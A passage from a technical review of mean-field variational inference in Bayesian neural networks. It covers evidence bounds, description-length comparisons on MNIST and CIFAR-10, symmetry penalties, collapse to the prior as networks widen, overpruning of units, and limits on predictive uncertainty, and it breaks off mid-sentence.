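The average log-likelihood never falls as $\beta$ rises, because its derivative is a variance. If the samples at each $\beta$ were exact, adding up the values at the left end of each interval would give a lower bound, and adding up those at the right end would give an upper bound.

Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, applied a variant of this method to larger networks. They assumed that a single peak dominates the posterior, fitted a diagonal Gaussian around it and integrated along a path between the two distributions. They used 500 MNIST digits, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Their figures give a log evidence of about −153 nats (standard deviation 13 over 28 repetitions) for a network with one hidden layer of 40 units, and about −2,485 nats (standard deviation 173 over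 28 repetitions) for one with three such layers. The layer sizes imply 10,690 and 13,970 parameters, respectively.

The repetitions do not test the assumption of a single peak. If the sampler stayed within one ordering of the 40 hidden units, the other orderings would add $\log 40!$, or 110 nats, to the smaller network's log evidence, about eight times the stated standard deviation. The deeper network's log evidence is far below the −1,151 nats that uniform guessing would achieve on 500 digits. Its prior was uniform over a range 50 times wider than the usual starting values for training, and most networks drawn from it presumably make confident but wrong predictions. This study also has no ELBO for comparison.

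These estimates are for networks with 156 and roughly 14,000 parameters, which are not necessarily the largest measured, and neither provides guaranteed upper and lower bounds. Laplace approximations, which fit a Gaussian at one peak of the posterior, are feasible for larger networks but can overestimate or underestimate the evidence.

### The evidence as a sum of predictions

The evidence can also be written without any integral over the prior. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of all the outputs is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

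$$\log p(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, D_{<n}).$$

Here $D_{<n}$ is the data before example $n$. Each factor is the Bayesian model's predictive distribution given only the earlier examples. The log evidence is therefore the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each training output before learning from it.

In the earlier example, a weight had two equally probable values, which gave the data probability 0.8 or 0.2. If the same observation occurs twice, the first prediction is 0.5, as before, and the second uses the posterior and is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Their product, 0.34, equals the average of $0.8^2$ and $0.2^2$ over the prior. The order of the examples changes the individual log probabilities but not their sum.

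For a network, every term requires a new posterior, so the formula does not make the exact evidence easier to compute. A practical substitute based on it is to train an ordinary network on the examples so far, predict the next block, retrain and continue. The product of the predicted probabilities is a proper probability for the labels, but it comes from a different predictor and has no fixed relation to the Bayesian model's evidence.

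### Code lengths on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Any method that assigns a probability to a set of labels can also compress them to a number of bits equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this to compare variational training with sequential retraining. As in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the receiver already has the inputs, which here are images. The length of the variational code is the negative ELBO, which exceeds the length of an ideal Bayesian code by exactly the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence.

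The variational code used small fully connected and convolutional networks with a mean-field Gaussian $q$. The network and the prior standard deviation, 0.05, were chosen to make the code as short as possible. For the sequential code on MNIST, the sender encodes the first 8 labels with uniform probabilities. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, with the same random seed, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next 8. Both sides retrain at 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 32,768 labels. The best networks for this code had 8 convolutional layers on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

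| Code | MNIST (kbits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Sequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Sequential, switching between networks | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The variational code was nearly six times as long as the sequential one on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. Poor early predictions add to the sequential code's length. On CIFAR-10, the large network needed 5,000 labels before its total code length was shorter than that of uniform guessing, although its predictions for new labels were already better after 1,000. Switching to a simpler predictor for the early blocks shortened the code by more than 10 kbits.

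The comparison proves that a much shorter code for the same labels exists, so a method that explicitly minimises code length produced a code far longer than the minimum. The difference of 20 kbits on MNIST, or about 13,900 nats, does not measure the gap, because the sequential networks were larger, used dropout, and at each stage used a single setting of the weights instead of a posterior average. On CIFAR-10, their training also included altered copies of the images. The results show only that the variational network's gap on MNIST is between zero and 16,700 nats, the full length of its code. On CIFAR-10 the upper limit is 61,700 nats.

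Blier and Ollivier consider three explanations for the long variational codes. The optimiser may have missed the best $q$, the variational family may contain no good $q$, or the exact evidence of these models may be low. Only the first two would produce a gap. They did not expect the choice of prior to be a key factor, because Gaussian priors with various variances gave similar results.

There is direct evidence that optimisation can fail badly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. From a random start, variational training reached a KL term of 2.8 million bits and a data term of 240 bits. When they set the starting weights by hand to implement a simple algorithm, the same objective reached a total of 870 bits. Both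 networks fitted the training data perfectly, but only the hand-initialised one also handled test strings outside the training range. The difference between the two totals measures only the failure of the optimiser, because training adjusts the prior along with $q$ and the two solutions therefore belong to different Bayesian models. With a fixed prior, the difference would be a lower bound on the first network's gap.

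Variational training of a network can give a shorter code than sequential retraining. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained small classifiers to predict parts of speech from the internal representations of a language model called ELMo. They used about 950,000 training labels and, for the variational code, a prior that removes unneeded units. On the middle of ELMo's three layers, the variational code took 85 kbits and the sequential code 96. The variational code was also shorter in their five other comparisons, which included control tasks with randomly assigned tags. Part of this advantage arises because the sequential code sends the first 0.1% of the labels by uniform guessing, which takes about 5 kbits, almost half of the difference on the middle layer.

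### A large network with a known evidence

Random labels make it possible to bracket the evidence of a much larger network. The evidences of all possible labellings of a dataset add up to 1. With ten classes, the average evidence over the $10^N$ labellings is therefore $10^{-N}$, whatever the network and the prior. If the labels are chosen uniformly at random, the log evidence has a less than 0.1% chance of exceeding $-N \log 10$ by more than 7 nats. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, this gives an upper bound on the log evidence of about −138,150 nats.

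Blier and Ollivier variationally trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, or about 239,000 parameters, on such labels. The code length converged to that of uniform guessing, and the weights contained no information about the labels. The ELBO was therefore close to the upper bound on the log evidence, and the gap was small compared with 138,000 nats. This shows that a $q$ containing no information about the labels can give a nearly tight bound, provided that the labels have no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same architecture gave a code shorter than uniform guessing, and about half of that code described the weights.

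## Why the bound pulls large networks back to the prior

When labels are random, $q$ should stay at the prior because there is nothing to learn. Mean-field training can also leave $q$ at the prior when the labels follow a pattern, if the network is large compared with the dataset. The exact posterior of such a network may fit the data well, but the ELBO is higher for a mean-field $q$ that ignores the data than for one that fits them. This can happen because the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence depends on $q$ and is often smaller near the prior.

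### Symmetry

A tanh layer has a second symmetry besides the $H!$ equivalent orderings of its $H$ hidden units. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can be flipped independently, so the layer has $H! \times 2^H$ equivalent settings. With 50 units, the sign flips add 35 nats to the 148 from the orderings. If the corresponding peaks of the posterior are well separated, a $q$ that matches one of them perfectly therefore has a gap of about 183 nats, again with no effect on its predictions.

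A penalty of 183 nats would not affect training if it applied to every $q$, but a $q$ equal to the prior avoids it. The prior has the same symmetries as the likelihood, so it covers all the equivalent settings. If the ELBO at the prior were 150 nats below the log evidence, it would be 33 nats higher than the ELBO of a $q$ that matched one peak perfectly. In practice, with so little to learn from the data, the peaks would probably overlap and the penalty would be smaller.

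Kurle and colleagues derive the size of this penalty for a general symmetry. They approximate the likelihood by a single Gaussian bump with independent weights and multiply it by the prior, which gives a mean-field distribution $q_0$. They then average the bump over all the transformations that leave the true likelihood unchanged and multiply the result by the prior, which gives a second distribution, $q_{\text{mix}}$. For swaps of hidden units, and for the shifts described below, the two have the same expected log-likelihood. Their ELBOs therefore differ only in the KL divergence to the prior $p$:

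$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}}).$$

Kurle and colleagues call this difference the invariance gap. It is zero when the bump is flat, because $q_0$ and $q_{\text{mix}}$ then both equal the prior. For swaps and sign flips, the gap is at most the logarithm of the number of equivalent settings, which is 183 nats for 50 tanh units, but there is no such limit for a continuous symmetry.

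### A continuous symmetry in linear regression

The main example in Kurle and colleagues' paper is a regression in which the output is the average of the weights plus noise. The likelihood depends only on this average, so raising some weights and lowering others by the same total does not change it, a property they call translation invariance. They make the prior variance of each weight proportional to the number of weights, so the prior distribution of the output is the same for any number of weights. Rescaling the weights gives the same kind of model as the earlier regression with ten observations and $P$ weights, where $f$ is the sum of the weights divided by $\sqrt{P}$.

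If the bump has variance $\lambda$ for each weight, the invariance gap in that regression is

$$\frac{P-1}{2}\left[\log\frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} - 1\right].$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the right mean, $q_{\text{mix}}$ is the exact posterior. The mean-field $q_0$ with the same parameters gives every weight a variance of 1/11, and its prediction for $f$ is also exact. With 1,000 weights, its ELBO is still 744 nats lower, which is the penalty calculated earlier for narrowing every weight. Maximising the mean-field ELBO instead gives $\lambda = P/10$. With 1,000 weights, the bump then has a variance of 100 and is almost flat, and the invariance gap is only 0.025 nats.

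An upper limit on the KL term shows why the ELBO cannot choose the accurate $q_0$. The best $q$, written $q^*$, must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, and it cannot do better than predict every training output exactly. For Gaussian noise of variance $v$ and a prior centred on zero, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(D \mid w)] \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[f(x_n)] + y_n^2}{2v}.$$

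For the ten outputs in the earlier example, the limit is 14.5 nats, whatever the number of weights. The exact posterior is 1.2 nats from the prior. The mean-field distribution with the same forecasts exceeds the limit once the network has 19 weights, and with 1,000 weights it is 745 nats from the prior.

The weights into a hidden unit can also vary without changing the likelihood. The unit's value depends on these weights only through one weighted sum, so many changes to them have no effect at a single data point. To keep the whole likelihood the same, a change must preserve the sum at every training input, which leaves fewer possible changes as the inputs vary in more directions. The symmetry under swaps remains regardless of the amount of data. Kurle and colleagues have no efficient way to calculate the invariance gap for a network and ran no experiments on networks, so its size in a trained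 network is unknown. If they could calculate it, they could add it to the training objective and still use the simple $q_0$ for prediction.

### What happens as a network gets wider

In linear regression, the mean-field optimum keeps the exact mean and only its variance returns to the prior. In a network with hidden layers, the mean can disappear as well. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove this for networks of any depth. Their model with one hidden layer of $H$ units and $D$ inputs is

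$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}} \sum_{j=1}^{H} b_j\, \phi\!\left(\frac{a_j^\top x}{\sqrt{D}} + c_j\right),$$

where $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its output weight, and every parameter has a standard Gaussian prior. The factor $1/\sqrt{H}$ keeps the prior variance of the output from growing with the width.

The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, Gaussian noise of fixed variance, and an activation function $\phi$ that is odd, meaning $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, and Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. It covers tanh and linear activations, and a more general version covers the sigmoid. Under these conditions, as all the hidden layers become wider, the predictive distribution of any optimal mean-field $q$ converges to that of the prior. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values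 at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and this limit depends on the data.

For one hidden layer, the proof runs as follows.

1. The upper limit on the KL term also applies here. The prior variance of the output settles to a constant as the network widens, so the limit does not grow with $H$.
2. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term is at least half the sum of the squared means of all the weights. The limit on the KL term therefore restricts the combined length of the mean vectors, however many weights there are.
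3. Under a mean-field $q$, the two layers are independent. The mean output is therefore the inner product of the mean output weights and the mean activations, divided by $\sqrt{H}$. An odd activation averages to zero when its incoming weights are centred on zero, and its bounded slope means that shifting those weights can move this average only a limited distance. Neither vector can grow with $H$, so the mean output shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{H}$.
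4. A longer argument shows that the variance of the output returns to its prior value. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs. Once both match the prior, moving $q$ away from the prior no longer improves the fit, so the optimal KL term goes to zero.

Steps 2 and 3, with sharper constants, give the bound

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \|x\|^2/D}{H}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

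The KL term needed to produce a given mean output therefore grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. For a single input $x = 1$ and a mean output of 1, the minimum is about $1.06\sqrt{H}$ nats, or 106 nats with 10,000 units. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues prove that the mean and variance return to the prior, but convergence of the whole predictive distribution is only a conjecture.

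The theorem describes the mean-field distributions that maximize the ELBO and does not limit what the mean-field family can represent. Coker and colleagues point to earlier work showing that sufficiently wide mean-field networks with two hidden layers can produce any mean and variance of the output. Such distributions still exist as the network widens, but their ELBO is too low for them to be optimal.

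### How wide is wide

Coker and colleagues warn that their constants are too loose to be useful at the widths people normally train. For example, suppose two observations have outputs −1 and 1 at inputs −1 and 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the network uses tanh units. The KL term is then at most 200 nats, and the bound guarantees a mean output below 0.1 only with more than about 3.6 million units.

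In experiments, the return to the prior happened at much smaller widths. One experiment used ten networks at each width, trained on two observations with outputs of −1 and 1. Above about 1,000 units, the predictive mean was within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean. Other experiments used tanh networks trained on two real regression datasets and several synthetic ones. As these networks became wider, their mean predictions moved towards zero and their error on test data rose.

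With more data, the effect appears only at larger widths. The upper limit on the KL term grows in proportion to the number of observations $N$, and for $L$ hidden layers the proof requires the width to be large compared with $N^{L+1}$. With 1,000 observations, that is far more than a million units for one hidden layer and far more than a billion per layer for two. Coker and colleagues do not know whether deeper networks really need so much more width or whether the analysis is just less precise for them.

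The result does not extend to every activation function. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$, is not odd, and its average over weights centred on zero is positive and depends on the input. Giving every output weight a mean of $1/\sqrt{H}$ adds this average to the network's output. This increases the KL divergence from the prior by half a nat at any width, because the squared means sum to 1. Coker and colleagues construct data along the resulting curve and prove that the optimal predictive mean does not return to the prior on such data. A similar construction works for any commonly used activation that is not odd.

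This way of changing the mean adds little to the KL penalty but provides only one particular curve, so it does not guarantee a good fit to other data. On the two observations, a ReLU network with about four million units stayed close to the prior. On the larger set of regression problems, ReLU networks consistently fitted the data worse as they became wider, but they clearly approached the prior on only some datasets. Coker and colleagues leave the general behaviour of ReLU networks open and advise great care with mean-field inference even at ordinary widths.

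### An exact solution for linear networks

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, find the exact width at which the mean is certain to have disappeared in a simpler case. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} b_j\, a_j^\top x.$$

The $d$ input weights of each unit have prior variance $1/d$, and the output weights have prior variance $1/H$, which has the same effect as the factor $1/\sqrt{H}$ above. Under $q$, the units are independent, and so are the input and output weights of each unit. The inputs are scaled so that the average of $x_n x_n^\top$ is the identity matrix. Let $R$ be the average of $y_n x_n$, which is the least-squares estimate of the coefficients.

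A unit is active if any of its weights has a non-zero mean. The first theorem states that every global optimum has at most one active unit. The paper then shows that there are no active units at all when

$$H > \frac{N^2 \|R\|^2}{v^2 d},$$

and that as $H$ grows further, the predictive distribution converges to that of the prior.

The means affect the fit only through the coefficient vector $u = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[b_j]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j]$. Producing a given $u$ adds at least $\sqrt{dH}\,\|u\|$ nats to the KL term. A single active unit achieves this minimum, and the conditions on the variances rule out spreading $u$ over several units. The expected log-likelihood improves by at most $(N/v)\|R\|\,\|u\|$ nats. Both bounds are proportional to $\|u\|$, so once the network is wide enough for the first to exceed the second, even a small non-zero mean lowers the ELBO. In linear regression with weights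 of unit prior variance, shifting the mean of $f$ by $u$ adds only $u^2/2$ nats to the KL term, however many weights there are. A small enough shift towards the data therefore raises the ELBO, so the mean does not collapse to zero.

The ten observations from the regression example fit this setting if each has a single input equal to 1. The noise variance is 1 and the outputs average 1, so the formula guarantees that no unit is active in a network with more than 100 units. Solving the paper's equations for the optimum gives a predictive mean of exactly $0.9 - \sqrt{H}/10$ for networks of up to 81 units and zero for larger ones.

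| Hidden units $H$ | Mean-field mean of $f$ | Mean-field variance of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.98 |

As the network widens, the exact posterior approaches a mean of 0.909 and a variance of 0.091, the same values as in the regression. The log evidence approaches −15.34 and the best mean-field ELBO approaches −23.69, so the gap approaches 8.35 nats. The limit in the regression was 3.80 nats, and the extra 4.55 nats here arise because the mean-field approximation loses the posterior mean.

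The exact posterior can fit the data without moving the mean of any weight. Flipping the signs of both weights of a unit leaves the posterior density unchanged, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero. The fit comes from small correlations between the input weight and the output weight of each unit. With 1,000 units, a correlation of about 0.03 in each produces a predictive mean of 0.909, and together these correlations add only about 0.4 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. A mean-field $q$ cannot have these correlations. To produce the same predictive mean, it has to shift the weights' means, which adds at least 28.7 nats to the KL divergence and improves the expected log-likelihood by only about 5. Zhang and Randrianarisoa propose studying families that allow dependence between the input and output weights of each unit.

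The threshold grows with the square of the number of observations. With 1,000 observations of the same kind, the mean would disappear only at about a million units, so this mechanism alone would not erase the mean from a network of ordinary width trained on a large dataset. The variance returns to the prior more easily, and does so even in regression on many random features, a result that Zhang and Randrianarisoa credit to Harvey, Petrov and Hughes. The theorems also apply only to global optima of linear networks, and it is not known whether gradient-based training reaches these optima in wide networks.

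### Pruned units in trained networks

Researchers had seen units become inactive in trained networks before these proofs existed. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units on the Boston house-price data. In 39 of the units, the posterior for the output weight was concentrated at zero and the posteriors for the incoming weights had returned to the prior. Only the other 11 units affected the predictions.

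Trippe and Turner explain this by the number of weights on each side of a unit. When a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect the fit, so their exact conditional posterior equals the prior and they add nothing to the KL term. The Boston data have 13 inputs, and under a standard Gaussian prior, 13 incoming weights with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 would add about 25 nats. One output weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds about 4. Switching off a unit therefore raises the ELBO unless the unit improves the fit by more than the difference. The ELBO rises partly because switching off the unit moves the relevant part of the exact posterior towards the prior, where a mean-field $q$ matches it more closely.

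Unlike these units, the inactive units in Zhang and Randrianarisoa's linear network have output weights with a mean of zero but nearly their full prior variance, so they still add noise to the prediction. Trippe and Turner's network has no factor of $1/\sqrt{H}$, so each output weight left at the prior would add substantial noise. Narrowing the weight's distribution around zero therefore raises the ELBO.

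The ELBO rose steadily during training, but the predictive log-likelihood improved and then got worse on both the training and test data. Because it also got worse on the training data, the decline indicates underfitting rather than overfitting. Stopping training earlier would have given a lower ELBO but better predictions.

To check whether the optimiser was responsible, Trippe and Turner generated data from a 50-unit network with weights drawn from the prior, then started a mean-field $q$ at the true weights with very small variances. Many units still dropped out, although fewer did with 100 observations than with 5 or 25. The functions drawn from the trained $q$ had a few distinct steps, one for each remaining unit. With so few observations, the exact posterior should be broad for most output weights, but $q$ was tightly concentrated around zero for them. Neither misspecification nor a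 bad starting point can explain this result.

A less restrictive family did not solve the problem in their experiments, which compared three Gaussian families on six small regression datasets: fixed variances, mean-field with learned variances, and full covariance within each layer. The full-covariance family had a lower average test log-likelihood than the mean-field family on all six datasets, although the difference on wine quality was within the error. On the yacht data, the scores were −0.70 nats per example with fixed variances, −1.00 with mean-field and −2.26 with full covariance.

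The full-covariance networks could not use a technique that reduces gradient noise, so worse optimisation may account for part of their deficit. Trippe and Turner argue that fixed variances help because they prevent the network from switching off units, but fixed variances had a clear advantage only on the yacht dataset. On the other five datasets, the two scores were close, and learned variances did slightly better on two.

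The same behaviour can look like useful compression. Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from their MNIST network, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner consider the behaviour a shortcoming of variational inference. The MNIST result does not show which view is right, because the network may have had more weights than the task required. The simulation is stronger evidence that variational training removes too much, because the exact posterior there is known to come from a model with 50 working units.

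### Balancing the two terms of the ELBO

In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as an imbalance between the two terms of the ELBO. They study a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the average of its $H$ hidden units. The expected log-likelihood is a sum over $N$ observations, while the KL term is a sum over the $H$ units. If typical units move a fixed distance from the prior, the KL term grows with $H$, but the maximum possible gain in expected log-likelihood does not.

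Huix and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the optimal mean-field Gaussian to the prior goes to zero as the width $H$ grows. Their result holds for squared error and cross-entropy, and for any Lipschitz activation, including ReLU. This does not contradict the ReLU counterexample, because they divide the output by $H$ rather than $\sqrt{H}$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that with this scaling, the prior concentrates on a single function as the network widens. For a fixed dataset, even the exact posterior over the weights then approaches the prior. The result is therefore less informative about the mean-field approximation than Coker and colleagues' theorem, in which the exact posterior still depends on the data.

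As a remedy, Huix and colleagues multiply the KL term by

$$\eta = \tau\,\frac{N}{H},$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant that the user chooses. Both terms are then proportional to the number of observations, and neither dominates as the network widens. With 60,000 observations, 600,000 hidden units and $\tau = 1$, for example, the KL term has a weight of 0.1. They prove that, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the reweighted ELBO differs from a simpler limiting objective by at most a constant times $N/H$. That objective depends only on how the parameters of $q$ are distributed across the hidden units.

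They tested different values of $\tau$ with a linear model on MNIST and a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Large values kept $q$ near the prior and reduced accuracy, while small values gave high accuracy and high confidence. The calibration error, which measures how far a network's confidence differs from its actual accuracy, was low at both extremes and higher in between. A network near the prior can have a low calibration error because its accuracy and confidence are both low, so a low error is not evidence that a network has learned much. The residual network shows a similar pattern, but it does not test the proposed formula directly because the theory covers only one hidden layer.

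The reweighting also changes what the spread of $q$ means. In ordinary Bayesian inference the KL term keeps a weight of 1, so the likelihood gains influence as observations accumulate and the posterior narrows. With a weight of $\tau N/H$, doubling the data doubles both terms, so $q$ does not narrow. Huix and colleagues conclude that training then amounts to minimising a penalised training loss, and that its uncertainty estimates need careful interpretation even when its accuracy and calibration compare well with those of ordinary training. Zhang and Randrianarisoa find that in their linear network no weight of the form $\tau/H^c$, with constant $\tau$ and $c$, restores both the exact predictive mean and the exact predictive variance.

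## How factorised weight distributions change the predictions

A mean-field network of moderate width usually learns from its data, but its predictions can still differ from those of the exact posterior because $q$ drops the correlations between weights. Mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty in the weights, but whether it also underestimates uncertainty in the predictions depends on the input.

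### Narrow weights and wide forecasts

The standard illustration shows a correlated two-dimensional Gaussian as a long tilted ellipse, with the best diagonal Gaussian as a smaller shape inside it. Similarly, in linear regression, each weight's variance under the best diagonal $q$ is at most its exact variance. On several non-Gaussian posteriors, Margossian and Saul found that some individual variances were too large, but that the variances still shrank on average.

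Odgers and colleagues explain this shrinkage, and its effect on linear regression forecasts, by looking at the posterior along its own axes. Let $\delta_k$ be the exact posterior variance along axis $k$, and let $c_{jk}$ be the squared component of that axis in the direction of weight $j$. For each weight, the $c_{jk}$ sum to 1. The exact variance of the weight and its variance under the best mean-field $q$ are then

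$$\mathrm{Var}_p(w_j) = \sum_k c_{jk}\,\delta_k, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \Big(\sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\delta_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The exact variance of each weight is an arithmetic mean of the $\delta_k$, and the mean-field variance is a harmonic mean with the same coefficients. The harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so no weight has a larger variance under $q$ than under the exact posterior. A harmonic mean is also never smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so every $\sigma_j^2$ is at least as large as the smallest $\delta_k$. This makes $q$ at least as wide as the exact posterior along the axis that the data determine best. If all weights have the same prior variance, this axis is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

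In the earlier regression with ten observations and two weights, the exact posterior variances along the two axes are 1/11 and 1. Their arithmetic mean is 0.545, and their harmonic mean, which is the mean-field variance, is 0.167. The mean-field variance is 1.83 times the exact one along the data and 0.17 times the exact one across them. These ratios average to 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that the average over all the posterior's axes is always 1. A $q$ that is too narrow along one axis must therefore be too wide along another. With 1,000 weights, 999 of the ratios are 0.99 and the other is 10.9.

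Their main theorem concerns the average over the training inputs. The average of $x_n x_n^\top$ is $(v/N)(L - I)$, where $L$ is the posterior precision and $v$ the noise variance. For a weight distribution with covariance $A$, the average variance of $f$ at the training inputs is therefore $(v/N)$ times the trace of $LA$ minus the trace of $A$. The trace of $LA$ equals $P$ for the exact posterior, where $A = L^{-1}$. It also equals $P$ for the best mean-field $q$, because $\sigma_j^2 = 1/L_{jj}$. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

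$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_q[f(x_n)] - \mathrm{Var}_p[f(x_n)]\Big) = \frac{v}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_p(w_j) - \sigma_j^2\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the total amount by which $q$ underestimates the variances of the weights, multiplied by $v/N$, and it is never negative. The more $q$ underestimates these variances, the more it overestimates the variance of the predictions at the training inputs.

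The mean-field approximation $q$ can overestimate the variance of $f$ at training inputs but underestimate it at new inputs from the same source. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average variance of $f$ is proportional to the sum of the weights' variances, which $q$ underestimates. In the earlier example with random Gaussian inputs and as many observations as weights, the exact variance of $f$ averages about 0.38 at training inputs and 0.62 at new ones, while the mean-field variance averages about 0.50 at both.

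Real inputs tend to vary mostly in a few directions, and new inputs tend to vary in the same ones. Odgers and colleagues tested several real regression datasets, using 500 fixed bell-shaped functions of the inputs as features. They had to narrow the mean-field forecasts to match the exact ones at the training inputs and at held-out inputs of the same kind, but they often had to widen them at inputs from outside the training range. In a one-dimensional example with 16 such functions, the mean-field forecasts matched the exact ones well. With 1,024 functions, the exact forecasts hardly changed, but the mean-field ones became far too uncertain.

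This error can worsen predictions more than ignoring the uncertainty in the weights altogether. In the ten-observation example with 1,000 weights, using the posterior mean alone lowers the expected log score of a new output at the training input by 0.002 nats relative to the exact forecast, while the mean-field forecast lowers it by 0.075 nats. Odgers and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with 1,024 weights.

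They also trained two small neural networks on one-dimensional data with IVON, a mean-field optimiser. Both networks had two hidden layers and fitted the data reasonably well, but the one with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty intervals than the one with 16. This experiment cannot show how much of the extra width is error, because there was no exact posterior to compare against.

### Between two clusters of data

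In linear regression, even the exact posterior variance of $f$ is a convex function of the input, so it cannot be low at two clusters of data and high between them. A network with a hidden layer can have this higher variance between clusters under the exact posterior. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) prove that two common approximations prevent this in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

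For a mean-field Gaussian, take two inputs $a$ and $b$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than both,

$$\mathrm{Var}_q[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}_q[f(a)] + \mathrm{Var}_q[f(b)].$$

If the network's standard deviation is the same at $a$ and $b$, its standard deviation at $r$ can be at most 1.41 times as large. A similar bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle. The other approximation is Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random units at prediction time and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. If it never drops inputs, its variance is a convex function of the input, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

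The proof splits the variance of $f$ into two parts.

1. Fix the weights into the hidden layer. The remaining variance comes from the output weights $b_i$ and the output bias. Since these are independent, it equals the variance of the bias plus $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(b_i)\,\phi(z_i)^2$, where $z_i$ is the input to unit $i$ and $\phi$ is the ReLU.
2. Each $z_i$ is linear in $x$, so $\phi(z_i)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, which is convex. Adding these terms and averaging over the first layer keeps the result convex. With dropout the first layer is not random, so the proof ends here.
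3. Under a mean-field Gaussian, the random first layer adds $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[b_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\phi(z_i)]$. This part need not be convex, but the independence of the incoming weights restricts its shape enough to give the bound above.

Correlated output weights would add covariances to the first part. Negative covariances could lower the variance at both clusters and leave it high between them, much as they lower the variance of $f$ in the regression example. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove the bound, because it follows from the approximating family alone. The mean-field bound does depend on where the origin lies, so in one dimension it applies to clusters at −1 and 1 but not to clusters at 1 and 3.

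Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior has the missing peak in uncertainty, using two clusters of points in two dimensions and a network with 50 ReLU units. They compared the approximations with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it widens, and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. The two references agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field network's uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at them. Its standard deviation reached a maximum of about 0.4 over the whole plotted area, compared with roughly 9 for HMC.

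### What deeper networks can represent

The restriction disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region. Their construction makes the weights below the output almost deterministic and uses two units in the second hidden layer. One unit computes the desired mean, up to a constant, and has an output weight fixed at 1. The other computes the desired standard deviation and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes the desired variance.

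In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) go beyond the mean and variance and prove that such a network can approximate any continuous predictive density arbitrarily closely at each input if its second hidden layer is wide enough. One part of the network supplies a random number, and the rest approximates the inverse of the desired cumulative distribution function, which converts that number into a sample from the desired distribution.

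They also show how depth replaces correlations between weights. In a network without nonlinearities, the weight matrices multiply into one matrix that determines the output. With three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, its entries are

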